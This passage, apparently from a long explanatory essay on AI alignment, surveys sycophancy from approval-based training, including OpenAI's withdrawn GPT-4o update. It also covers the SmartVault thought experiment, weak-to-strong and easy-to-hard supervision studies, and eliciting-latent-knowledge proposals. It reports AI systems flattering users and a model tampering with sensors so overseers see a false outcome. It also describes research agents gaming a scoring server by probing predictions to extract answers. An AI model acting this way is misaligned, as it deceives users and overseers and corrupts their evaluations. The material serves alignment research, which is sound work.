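The reply has a point about judges, because the argument about approval concerns cases the judge can't check. But it doesn't address a second problem with the reading results. The SmartVault worry is about a model that has the information, whereas the model in the reading experiments saw only the start of a story and couldn't know the end. Those results mostly show a model learning to sound convincing about things it didn't know. The programming results are stronger evidence. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and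 limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect on programming.

### A chatbot that users liked too much

Chandna and colleagues did not question the general danger of training on approval. They said it had already caused trouble in deployed systems trained on users' feedback. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, because the update had made the model too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

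The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their reactions with other users'. Those who got the new version seemed to like it. The company's automated tests also generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the users' approval. The company later called this the wrong decision.

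Users' approval was part of both the reward in training and the evidence that the training had worked. An A/B test that measures whether people like the answers can't reveal that the model has learned to favor answers people like over good ones. The testers were the only independent check, and they had no numbers to counter the A/B results.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use had shown that something was wrong. The company changed the model's instructions that night and started restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

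### How strongly people reward agreement

Sycophancy continued after that update. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also used 2,000 Reddit posts in which people described a conflict and asked whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged all these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

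In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic version came away about 25% more convinced that they had been right, and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship, than those who talked to a non-sycophantic one. Across the study's three experiments, with 2,405 participants, people rated the sycophantic answers as higher in quality and were more inclined to use the model again.

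The models in that study included GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family, which are now old, but newer models don't seem much different in this respect. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared models by release date. All of them gave more supporting than opposing considerations, and the small upward trend since 2024 was not statistically significant.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) measured how much accuracy a model loses when it seeks approval. GPT-5.4-mini answered TruthfulQA questions under different instructions while a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. Its final answer was right 81.9% of the time when it was told to put accuracy before agreement, 59.6% with no special instructions, and 8.7% when it was told to be strongly sycophantic. On ordinary knowledge questions, where nobody argued with it, all the versions scored between 53% and 54.4%.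 So the instructions mainly changed whether the model would stick to a correct answer, rather than how much it knew.

The researchers then had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. The accurate version got the lowest ratings. On a five-point scale, people gave it 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.26 for the version without special instructions. They gave it 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. But the policy questions had no agreed right answers, so this doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers. The accurate version may also have had a colder tone, which could have lowered its ratings. And the sycophantic versions did not get significantly better ratings than the version without special instructions, which suggests that people may reward agreement only up to a point.

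The bias in training data may be weaker than these results suggest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human choices between AI answers. The two answers were often equally agreeable. Where they differed, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in two of the collections and 52% in the third. Often this was the right choice, because the user had made a valid claim. Results varied between collections when the user was wrong. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the more agreeable answer won by 23.4 percentage points in one collection and lost by 2.3 in another.

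Training can still turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed when this happens. To a first approximation, agreement becomes more common if the answers that endorse the user's belief earn a higher average reward than the others, among the answers the model was already giving. In a simplified case where agreeing earns an extra reward *g* and nothing else matters, the standard formula for RLHF gives

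odds of agreeing after training = odds before × *e*^(*βg*)

where *β* measures how strongly training pursues reward instead of keeping the model close to its original behaviour. In the usual statistical model of preferences, a 59% preference for agreement corresponds to *g* = ln(59/41), or about 0.36. Suppose the model agrees half the time at first. If *β* is 5, it will agree 86% of the time after training. A 52% preference would take it to only 60%.

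Real rewards also depend on accuracy and much else, so the effect can be far smaller. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an automated judge whose scoring rules emphasised values they chose as likely to favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness and empathy. This raised inappropriate agreement by only 2.95 percentage points compared with rules that played those values down. Putting a profile of the user directly before the question had a larger effect, 6.97 points across 14 models, and required no training. Human approval is therefore only one of several causes of sycophancy.

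### When hidden facts become a safety problem

A chatbot that flatters its users is far from catastrophic, but Christiano gives three conditions under which inaccessible information, which is information that people can't check or obtain by transfer, would become a serious safety problem.

For wrong answers to cause harm in this way, people must care about facts they cannot check. They usually do, because they care about what is really happening and not just what they can see. They want the diamond to be in the vault, and their friends to be happy as well as to smile. Someone who cared only about living as long as possible, and could get reliable predictions of their lifespan, could ask an AI which actions would lengthen it most. They wouldn't need to know anything else the AI had worked out.

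The information must also give a competitive advantage. Christiano imagines a company run entirely on A/B tests of things that are easy to measure. It would use up every resource it didn't measure. Its code would become impossible to maintain, its research would stall, and it would lose its customers' goodwill, get into trouble with regulators and struggle to hire people. It could also improve its measured results while doing hidden harm, for example by leaking important information or alienating an ally. Christiano fears that people who can ask their AI only about checkable facts would lose to AI systems that take everything into account, just as this company would lose to its rivals.

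Finally, some AI systems must be able to use the information to pursue long-term goals that conflict with people's interests. Christiano argues that people must be able to measure human flourishing to train an AI to pursue it, whereas an AI can be dangerous if training gives it any long-term goal that gaining influence would help it achieve. For instance, a system trained to maximise its reward over the next 50 minutes might generalise to maximising it over the next 50 years.

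The first condition is hard to dispute, and the company example makes the second plausible, at least for businesses. The third is the least certain. Christiano leaves open whether anyone would want to build such systems or might do so by accident. Without them, he says, the problem could be just that people miss out on some of the help AI could give them. That seems too mild, because choosing plans by approval can do harm without any long-term goal. For example, a SmartVault AI that plans only as far as tonight's video could still lose the diamond.

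### What can keep bad plans out

People don't need to see everything if they can measure something close enough to what they care about. This worked for the robot hand, where a few white lines let people tell a false grasp from a real one. It should keep working where a plan can't easily change the measurement without changing the thing being measured. A company's bank statement is a good measure of its money unless the AI can alter the statement. Christiano and colleagues favour having many independent sensors but don't want to rely on this, since a sophisticated enough plan might make all the sensors give false readings. They also think it is dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that guards it. Christiano doubts that good measures will be enough in the long run, but he isn't sure how bad the problem will be or how early it will appear.

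People could also refuse any plan they don't understand. This would stop the complicated tampering in the SmartVault, but it would also reject good plans that are complicated. The rule is sensible where a plan that people can follow would work almost as well. It is stricter than necessary where a separate check exists, as with the machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Christiano and colleagues object that if choosing incomprehensible plans by their predicted results turns out to be very effective, somebody will probably do it despite the risk. The GPT-4o update was a mild case of this pressure. OpenAI had a reason to hold the update back but no measured fault to cite, and it released the update because users liked it.

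People also discover many bad plans once someone carries them out. Losses from a trading plan show up in the accounts, and OpenAI learned of its mistake within days of releasing the update. Feedback from outcomes works well when the harm is visible, comes soon and can be undone. The update met these conditions reasonably well, since the company was watching how people used the model and still had the old version.

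Other harms are much harder to catch this way. If the SmartVault's owner checks on the diamond through the hacked camera, the outcome looks as good as the plan did. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, the people who had become less willing to repair a relationship were pleased with the chatbot, and the other person in the conflict never got to rate it. With a twenty-year policy, or a plan that gives away control of something important, the feedback may come too late to choose a different plan.

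## Experiments that train strong models on weak or easy labels

Nobody can count a model's mistakes on D′, because nobody has the answers. But researchers can build a smaller version of the problem in which they have the answers, keep them from the model, and use them after training to find out what it learned. In weak-to-strong experiments, they train a capable model on labels from a small model, which stands in for the human labeller and gives worse labels than the capable model could have given itself. In easy-to-hard experiments, they train the capable model only on easy questions with correct labels. These questions stand in for the ones people can check.

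### A small model in the labeller's place

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI introduced the first kind of experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, including the mistakes. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels. They treated this copy's score, the ceiling, as a measure of the larger model's full ability on the task.

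Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, the ceiling model gets 90%, and the student trained on the supervisor's labels gets 75%. The student has closed 15 points of the 30-point gap, so its PGR is 0.5. A student that always gave the supervisor's answer would score 60%, for a PGR of 0. If the supervisor were a person, a perfect human simulator would be such a student.

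The starting point of the scale needs some care, because a strong model may beat its supervisor before it has seen a single label. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, used a teacher with 1 billion parameters and a student with 13 billion, and tested both on multiple-choice questions about science and everyday knowledge. From their accuracy figures one can work out the PGR:

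| Model | Accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 43.1% | 0 |
| Student before training | 73.8% | 0.81 |
| Student trained on the teacher's labels | 74.7% | 0.83 |
| Student trained on correct labels | 81.2% | 1 |

The PGR of 0.83 is misleading here because the student would have had 0.81 without any training. The teacher's labels produced only 12% of the improvement that correct labels produced. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore report this percentage, which they call recovery, and it can't be compared directly with a PGR.

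### GPT-2 teaching GPT-4

OpenAI's experiments used models from the GPT-4 family that had only been pretrained. Pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest. Burns and colleagues gave the models 22 language benchmarks, which they turned into yes-or-no questions about subjects such as ethics and common sense. They also used chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best first move, and OpenAI's own data on which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred.

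| Task | PGR after ordinary training on weak labels |
|---|---|
| Language benchmarks | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 0.4 when the two models were close in size |
| Preferences between ChatGPT answers | Usually about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 |

Students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting, even though training rewarded them for agreeing with the supervisor. On the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a model of roughly GPT-2's ability supervised it. Larger students recovered a larger share of their gap on these tasks, but a smaller share in chess.

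The preference task most resembles how developers train chatbots, and it gave the worst results. Burns and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning from human feedback will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. They could not explain why preferences were so much harder than the language benchmarks. PGR rose by 10 to 20 points when they first trained the student on the conversations without the ratings, perhaps because this made the relevant ideas more prominent in the model.

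They also tried training a chain of models, each only somewhat larger than the one that labelled its data. This helped a lot in chess, where PGR was high when the gap between the two models was small and low when it was large. It helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on preferences.

### How much the students copied

A student with unlimited data and enough training should learn to copy its supervisor perfectly, because doing so minimises the loss. The real students moved partway towards this. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had finished one pass through the training set. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised PGR on the language tasks by about 15 points, but finding the peak requires the correct answers.

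The students' agreement with their supervisors is more direct evidence of copying. In many cases, a student agreed with its supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, so it must have copied some of the supervisor's mistakes. The largest students copied the fewest mistakes, although they had the most capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data.

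This is encouraging only if human errors are equally hard to learn, and they may be easier. GPT-4's pretraining consisted mostly of predicting what people write, and it gave the model little practice at predicting a small network's peculiar mistakes. Burns and colleagues list this difference among the main weaknesses of their method, and they ran several tests to measure how much it matters.

In one experiment, they trained simple classifiers on a larger model's internal features for science questions. When the supervisor used a subset of the features available to the student, the student could reproduce the supervisor's mistakes exactly and barely improved on it. They then made a second set of labels with the same error rate by flipping correct labels at random. Students trained on these were far more accurate than their labels. Trained classifiers therefore show the same difference between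 random and predictable mistakes that the earlier arithmetic showed for an ideal Bayesian.

In a second test, Burns and colleagues made copying trivial by adding a sentence to each question that gave the weak supervisor's opinion and asked what the student thought. Average PGR on the language tasks fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. The test is extreme, since the student could repeat the supervisor's answer without having to predict it, but it is not unrealistic, because people often include their own opinion when they ask a chatbot a question. The result supports the claim that if a strong model can easily tell what the labeller will say, ordinary training on the labels may produce answers no better than the labeller's.

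### Rewarding the student for disagreeing

To reduce copying, Burns and colleagues changed the loss so that the student could earn credit for trusting itself:

L = (1 − *α*) · CE(student, weak label) + *α* · CE(student, student's own best guess)

CE is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, and its second argument is the label. The "best guess" is the student's current answer rounded to yes or no. With *α* = 0.75, the value for the largest students, the student's own answer counts three times as much as the supervisor's label. The weight *α* starts at zero and rises during the first fifth of training, so the student learns the task from the labels before it starts to rely on its own answers.

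With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. The students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, and in a few cases their answers matched the truth more often than they matched the training labels. When the models were close in size, the new loss helped little or made results worse. The method relies on knowing roughly how many answers should be "yes", which is easy for balanced yes-or-no questions but hard for open-ended ones.

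The confidence loss strengthens whichever answer the student already leans towards, which in these experiments was usually the right one. If a model leaned towards the answer a person would give, the same loss would make it more confident in that answer. When the question included the supervisor's opinion, average PGR with the confidence loss was 0.046, with an uncertainty of 0.108, so it was hardly distinguishable from zero.

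Burns and colleagues' other main warning is that the pretraining data may already contain the answers, or something close to them. People have discussed simple science questions online many times, and a model trained on those discussions only needs a hint about which knowledge to use. Human text would not contain superhuman knowledge in the same way.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" includes a small test of this with photographs. The supervisor was AlexNet, Krizhevsky's ImageNet network, and the students were vision networks that had learned from images without any category labels. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time. The better student reached 64.2% after training on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% after training on correct ones, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) was 0.42. This shows that a student can beat its supervisor without having seen the answers in pretraining. But the correct labels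 came from people, so the test didn't involve knowledge that people lack.

### Correct labels for easy questions

Easy-to-hard experiments match the naive strategy more closely in one respect, because in that strategy people label only questions they can answer. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) ran many of these experiments on open models, mainly Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. They sorted questions by difficulty, using measures such as school grade, expert rating and number of reasoning steps, then trained the model on the easy questions and tested it on the hard ones.

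Their measure is similar to PGR, but its baseline is the untrained strong model. If the model gets 40% of hard questions right with no training, 60% after training on hard questions and 56% after training on easy ones, easy data has recovered 16 of the 20 points gained from hard data, or 80%. Across four data sets, easy data usually recovered between 70% and 100%. Training on easy data could even give better results than training on hard data when hard questions cost more to label or had more mistakes in their labels. Labels for specialist questions may well contain such mistakes, since experts with doctorates get as many as 40% of some sets of physics problems wrong.

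Some of the training consisted of only eight or ten solved examples in the prompt. Ten examples of school physics can't teach college physics, so the model must have had most of the ability already, and the examples showed it what kind of answer to give. Hase and colleagues similarly hypothesise that easy data draws out knowledge and skills from pretraining regardless of how hard the question is. They also noted that performance may begin to fall when the gap in difficulty between the training and test questions gets large enough.

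Later work found much more of this decline. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, took difficulty ratings from the results of thousands of language models instead of from people. They used a standard method from educational testing, in which the chance that model *j* answers question *i* correctly depends only on the difference between the model's ability *θⱼ* and the question's difficulty *βᵢ*:

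P(correct) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*θⱼ* − *βᵢ*)))

Fitting this formula to the results gives an estimate of each model's ability and each question's difficulty. Kordi and colleagues divided each of six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty, trained on one level at a time and tested on the others. Training helped most at neighbouring levels. It helped less at more distant levels, and sometimes left the model worse than it had been without training. On one broad knowledge test, a model trained on the easiest tenth of the questions did well on nearby levels, but its performance fell quickly from about the middle of the scale.

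The two studies have different results partly because they define "hard" differently. Kordi and colleagues found that human ratings of difficulty had little connection with difficulty for models. The number of reasoning steps, for instance, had a correlation with model difficulty of 0.49 on one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 on another. Many of the questions that Hase and colleagues counted as hard may have been easy for the model.

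Questions should be sorted into D and D′ by how hard they are for people, regardless of how easy a model finds them. The more hopeful result therefore covers the case that matters most for honesty, where the model has the information and people don't. The less hopeful one covers questions near the limit of the model's ability, where a wrong answer could just mean that the model doesn't know. Neither study used questions that no person could answer, because people had to write the answer key.

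The training method also matters. According to Kordi and colleagues, Sun and others found in 2024 that models fine-tuned on easy problems did not necessarily do better on hard ones, but that reward models trained on easy problems could still judge answers to hard ones. The ability to judge answers may transfer to harder problems better than the ability to produce them. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports a similar result for planning problems, where training on small instances improved results on larger ones under every method tested except plain supervised fine-tuning. Christiano's original description of the naive strategy uses that method.

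OpenAI's chess results are also discouraging. Burns and colleagues trained models on puzzles with low difficulty ratings, and the models improved on somewhat harder puzzles. On the hardest puzzles, they did about as well as before this training or slightly worse.

### Models that learned something close to the instruction

Average accuracy can hide which rule a model has learned. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, published in 2023, Clymer, Baker and colleagues built tests to reveal that rule. They trained reward models to choose the better of two answers to an instruction, and tested them on 69 kinds of change between training and use. In some cases, the training and test data simply differed a lot. For example, after training on Python programming questions, a model based on LLaMA-30B picked the better answer to questions about US history 84% of the time.

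Other tests, designed to separate instruction-following from similar rules, showed that the model had not learned to judge whether an answer follows the instruction. One type of prompt prohibited answering in a certain way but offered $100 to anyone who did. Models trained on ordinary instructions often preferred the prohibited answer. They also preferred accurate answers when the instruction asked for inaccurate ones, and their preferences reflected common human misconceptions.

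Clymer and colleagues think the models favoured a type of character found in internet text, who is usually helpful and well informed but also likes money. In ordinary training data, that character and a strict follower of instructions choose the same answer. Before training, the model already assigned one of the two answers a higher probability as text. After training, it chose that answer on 70% of test questions and the correct answer on only 66%. Larger models did better on the large changes but, on average, no better on the tests that targeted a particular wrong rule.

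The best of the seven training methods, which worked directly on the model's internal activity, still performed close to chance or below it on 6 of the 15 hardest changes. The models are old, and current ones may well pass these tests. But passing would not show that a model had learned the rule its developers intended, because it can generalise impressively from programming to history while following a different one. Clymer and colleagues also point out that a model could do all their tasks by imitating human judgement. Their tests can therefore reveal some unintended rules, but they can't distinguish a model that reports honestly from one that is good at simulating careful people.

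### Nine agents and one score

By 2026 the main change was that AI agents were doing the research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that worked in parallel and shared their results. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was one with 4 billion. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot answers was better. Two of the human researchers had first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

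Each agent started from a different vague suggestion, such as reweighting the data. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and performed worse. They also performed worse when they had to follow a fixed workflow.

The most successful method that Wen and colleagues describe in detail scored 0.93. It first looks in the student's internal activity for a signal that reverses when the two answers trade places, and compares this signal with the teacher's labels. In training, it gives more weight to examples where the signal and the label agree. Next, it makes small random changes to the student and adjusts it in whichever direction makes its choices more confident and less dependent on the order of the answers. This step uses no labels. Finally, the method averages the answers of 16 students trained this way.

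Another method, which scored 0.78, treats each teacher label as unreliable evidence, as in Bayes' rule. It estimates how often the teacher is wrong on different sorts of question and combines the label with the student's own prediction. Where the teacher seems unreliable, the student's prediction determines the result. A simpler method scored 0.68 by training first on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, then more gently on all of them.

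Like OpenAI's confidence loss, most of these methods rely less on the teacher and more on what the student already represents. They suit a student that represents the right answer but needs help to use it. They also assume that a confident, consistent answer is usually correct. A human simulator can be confident and consistent too, because the person it predicts would normally prefer the same answer whichever option was shown first.

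The agents' methods transferred unevenly. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same project, reports that their best method had a PGR of 0.94 when the researchers applied it to judging mathematical answers and 0.47 for code. The second method the researchers tried got 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's initial predictions, which were much weaker for code.

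The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production systems. It improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. According to the full report, this was the method that scored 0.78, so the methods that scored above 0.9 have not been tested in production. The summary nevertheless calls it the agents' most effective method. The production model's initial opinions were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they asked for those opinions too simply, by requiring an immediate choice between A and B.

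### How the agents gamed the score

The agents had no access to the correct answers, but they could submit predictions to a server as often as they liked and get a PGR score back. This let them extract some of the answers. An agent would take the five questions it was least sure about and change its predictions one at a time to see whether the score went up. Agents also trained many copies of a student with different random seeds, kept the one that happened to score best and used it to train the next generation.

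Other agents found methods that used neither the teacher nor the student. On the mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, or identified which AI model had written each program and how often that model was right. The researchers had not foreseen any of these tricks, and they disqualified the entries they caught. They had chosen the chat task for the main search because it was harder to game.

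Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extreme, around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Wen and colleagues admit that unlimited scoring made their test set part of the search. Some of the 0.97 is therefore probably due to luck or a good fit to that particular test. The 0.94 on mathematics suggests that most of it is not, although the researchers allowed some retuning for the new task.

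The gaming matters beyond this project, where the search could score methods against correct answers. Anthropic chose the problem because it allowed such scoring, and says that most alignment problems aren't nearly as neat. Developers searching for the best way to get honest answers on D′ would have to score methods by human judgement or some internal check. The search would then favour methods that satisfied the human judge or the check, for the same reasons that apply to choosing plans by approval.

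### Deciding which labels to trust

Another approach keeps ordinary training but removes labels that are probably wrong. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activity whether its answer was correct. They trained this filter on one set of labelled questions, applied it to a different set, and trained the student only on the answers it rated most likely to be correct. On the knowledge questions where the 13-billion-parameter student had gained almost nothing from its teacher, its accuracy rose to 80.9%, almost the same as the 81.2% it reached when trained on correct labels.

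On chess puzzles, filtered labels sometimes worked better than the official ones, partly because the official solution isn't always the only good move. When the filter kept a move that the data set counted as wrong, a chess engine often rated it higher than the official solution. Training a chain of models also helped. A 14-billion-parameter student at the end of a chain solved 48.2% of the puzzles, compared with 44.1% when the smallest model taught it directly and about 40% with official labels.

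The gains on competition mathematics are harder to credit to the filter. Filtered answers from a teacher that solved only about 4% of the test problems raised a student's score from 18.9% to 26.6%, close to the 27.4% it reached when trained on correct answers. But an unfiltered selection of the teacher's answers raised the score to 26.0%.

Such a filter has two limitations as a remedy for the naive strategy. It is trained on questions with known answers, so its accuracy has to transfer from D to D′, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that the filter became less reliable when the form of the task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. It also needs access to the labeller's internal activity, which is available for a small language model but not for a person. Developers could use it when one AI supervises another, but the first AI supervisor in that chain would still have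 learned from people.

### Why students surpass their teachers

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, explain part of the effect with a simple class of learners. Call the supervisor's error *e*, and divide it into a part that the student is able to represent, *e*ᵣ, and a remainder that it can't, *e*ₙ. For a student that learns the closest fit it can represent, the average squared errors are

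supervisor: ‖*e*ᵣ‖² + ‖*e*ₙ‖²

student: *A* + ‖*e*ᵣ‖²

where *A* is the error the student would have made even with correct labels. The student inherits the mistakes it can represent and filters out the others, so it beats the supervisor whenever ‖*e*ₙ‖² is larger than *A*.

Suppose the supervisor's error is 5 and *A* is 1. The student's error is 2 if only 1 of the 5 is representable, but 6, worse than the supervisor's, if all 5 are. Two equally accurate supervisors can therefore leave the same student with very different errors, and a less accurate supervisor can produce a more accurate student than a more accurate supervisor does.

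Applied to people, the formula implies that a model good enough to understand human misconceptions would not filter them out of human labels, because it can represent them. This seems to contradict the finding that larger students copied fewer mistakes, but a model can be able to represent a mistake without learning it quickly. Those students trained briefly, on errors that pretraining had not prepared them for. Li and Cai's theory covers linear learners and doesn't describe the fine-tuning of a whole network.

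*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three other explanations from earlier theory: the student has more capacity, its training favours simple rules more strongly, or it stops training before it has absorbed all the teacher's errors. The paper also studies the effect of how many examples the teacher labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's error and concludes that the teacher must generalise well and the student must not train on the teacher's labels for too long.

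In favourable conditions the improvement can be large. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, analysed simple two-layer networks and found cases in which the student's error shrinks as the square of the teacher's. In these cases, reducing the teacher's error to a tenth reduces the student's to about a hundredth. They also identified conditions in which the student doesn't improve on the teacher at all.

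These analyses barely cover pretraining, which most researchers think is the source of the student's advantage. Awano and Suzuki (2026) included it in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. In their model, a task depends on one direction in a space with *d* dimensions, and pretraining has narrowed the possible directions to a much smaller space with *s* dimensions. They proved that a two-layer network can then find the direction from a weak teacher's outputs with roughly *s*^(3/2) examples, however large *d* is. If *d* is a million and *s* is 100, that is on the order of 1,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. The network also keeps what it had learned about other tasks.

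The theorem makes the idea of drawing out existing knowledge precise, and it probably describes much of what happened in the experiments. But it assumes that the teacher's internal features already point almost exactly in the right direction. A human labeller's answers point partly towards the truth and partly towards what people believe, and a language model has learned a great deal about both. The theorem doesn't cover a student that has to choose between them.

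### What a high PGR implies about honesty

Models trained on flawed labels are often more accurate than the labels, sometimes by a wide margin, which a model that only simulated its supervisor could not be. If honest answers were very hard for a network to learn and copying the supervisor very easy, the students should have scored close to zero everywhere, and they didn't. People who are optimistic about the naive strategy can fairly cite these results as evidence.

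But the supervisors in these experiments were usually small networks, and the arguments for expecting a model to simulate its supervisor are about human supervisors. Conditions closer to the human case gave worse results. Students did poorly when they could easily predict the supervisor's mistakes, and worst when the question stated the supervisor's opinion. These tests were artificial, so they don't show how a real model would treat real human labels, but they do show that the PGR measured with one kind of supervisor is weak evidence of the PGR with another.

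Some of the tasks also can't be used to test whether a model has learned the truth or human opinion. In OpenAI's preference data, the "correct" label is the answer that people preferred, so even a student with a PGR of 1 would only have learned to predict human preferences very well. That may be useful for training a chatbot, but the SmartVault's owner needs a model that reports the truth even when people would believe something else.

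Even when the correct labels are facts, an average can hide the failures that matter. In the example with a supervisor at 60% and a ceiling at 90%, a PGR of 0.97 means the student gets 89.1% right, which is nine answers short of the ceiling on 1,000 questions. If people held a firm misconception about nine of those questions, the student could repeat all nine errors and still score 0.97. A useful test would report accuracy separately on the questions where the supervisor is confidently wrong and the ceiling model is right.

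Researchers could also use better stand-ins for the supervisors and the tasks. Burns and colleagues suggest having eight- or nine-year-old children supervise a strong model, which would replace a small network's errors with human ones. Clymer and colleagues suggest tasks at which language models already beat people, such as predicting the next word of a text. On these tasks, the correct answer is available, and a model that imitates a person gives a worse answer. A high PGR in an experiment that used both child supervisors and such tasks would be much better evidence about honesty than any result so far.

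It would still concern questions with an answer key. Li and Cai proved that, without one, it is sometimes impossible to tell whether a student has improved on its supervisor. They describe two possible worlds with the same inputs, supervisor's labels and student's answers. Only the truth differs, and it makes the student better than its supervisor in one world and worse in the other. Some correct labels would show which is better, and the number needed depends partly on how large the difference between student and supervisor is. For the executives' private talks, those labels would have to come from someone who was present.

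## Attempts to make models report what they know

Developers can't correct a reporter's mistakes on D′ because they have no answer key for it. Some researchers have looked for a training method that would produce an honest reporter using only D. Others examine a model's written reasoning or its activations (the numbers a network computes between input and output) to find out what it knows.

### Labellers who know more than the observer

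Many of the training proposals come from the builder-breaker game that Christiano and colleagues played with the SmartVault. One early idea was to add cases to the training data D that would fool an ordinary labeller. A trusted person operates the vault and tries to trick the people watching. The operator then writes the label, because the operator knows what the plan was meant to do.

Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42 and exploits 9. An observer checks 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates the observer now gets the label wrong, while the honest reporter gets it right.

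The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter matches every label, because the operator can only use tricks that a person could think of, but it still misses an attack based on physics that no human knows.

The builder can then give people AI assistants that run experiments and explain the results. Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that the assistants are honest and work as well as possible. They still find a counterexample, because explaining something may take far more computation than learning to predict it. For instance, training a network to predict how proteins fold could take much less computation than training one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. They require a solution to add only a little to the computation needed to train the AI, so the assistants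 may reach that limit before people have learned everything the predictor has. In that case, a reporter that simulates these people would miss whatever they hadn't learned.

This counterexample depends heavily on the limit. A developer willing to spend ten times as much on assistants could move many questions from D′ into D, which would be useful even if some remained in D′. The builder next proposed imitative generalisation, which searches directly for the knowledge that would most improve people's predictions.

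### Penalties on the human simulator

If more informed labels can't separate the two reporters, a developer could penalise something about how the simulator works. Christiano and colleagues considered several such penalties.

Penalties on complexity or computing time can fail if the predictor is so large that translating its knowledge into answers takes more bits, or more time, than simulating a person. A developer could instead penalise the use of results that the predictor computes late, because simulating a person requires the finished video, which the predictor computes last. This penalty fails when the predictor computes what happens only after it has computed that people will be fooled.

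Another penalty relies on a translation being specific to one predictor. To decide whether there is a diamond in the room, an honest reporter might check whether the predictor's 38th and 187th nodes are equal. With a different predictor, this check would give nonsense. A human simulator only needs the video, so it would work with any predictor that represents video in the same way. A developer could therefore penalise reporters that work with many predictors.

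A bad reporter can avoid this penalty by storing a description of its own predictor and giving nonsensical answers when paired with any other. This is easy if the predictor has a short description. For instance, a physics simulation can track a vast number of atoms using a few laws.

Developers could also compare answers across cases. Suppose two plans are nearly identical, but the tampering is obvious in one and invisible in the other. A reporter that mentions tampering only in the obvious case looks suspicious. To pass such checks, a bad reporter would have to keep its answers consistent across many situations, which might take more computation than answering honestly. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some cheating strategy always exists, since otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth. They describe this argument as far from conclusive, and this is one of the places where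 they thought a solution might still be found.

### Proposals from the 2022 prize

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new proposals that handled all the counterexamples it had already published. It received 197 proposals and paid $274,000 for 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions.

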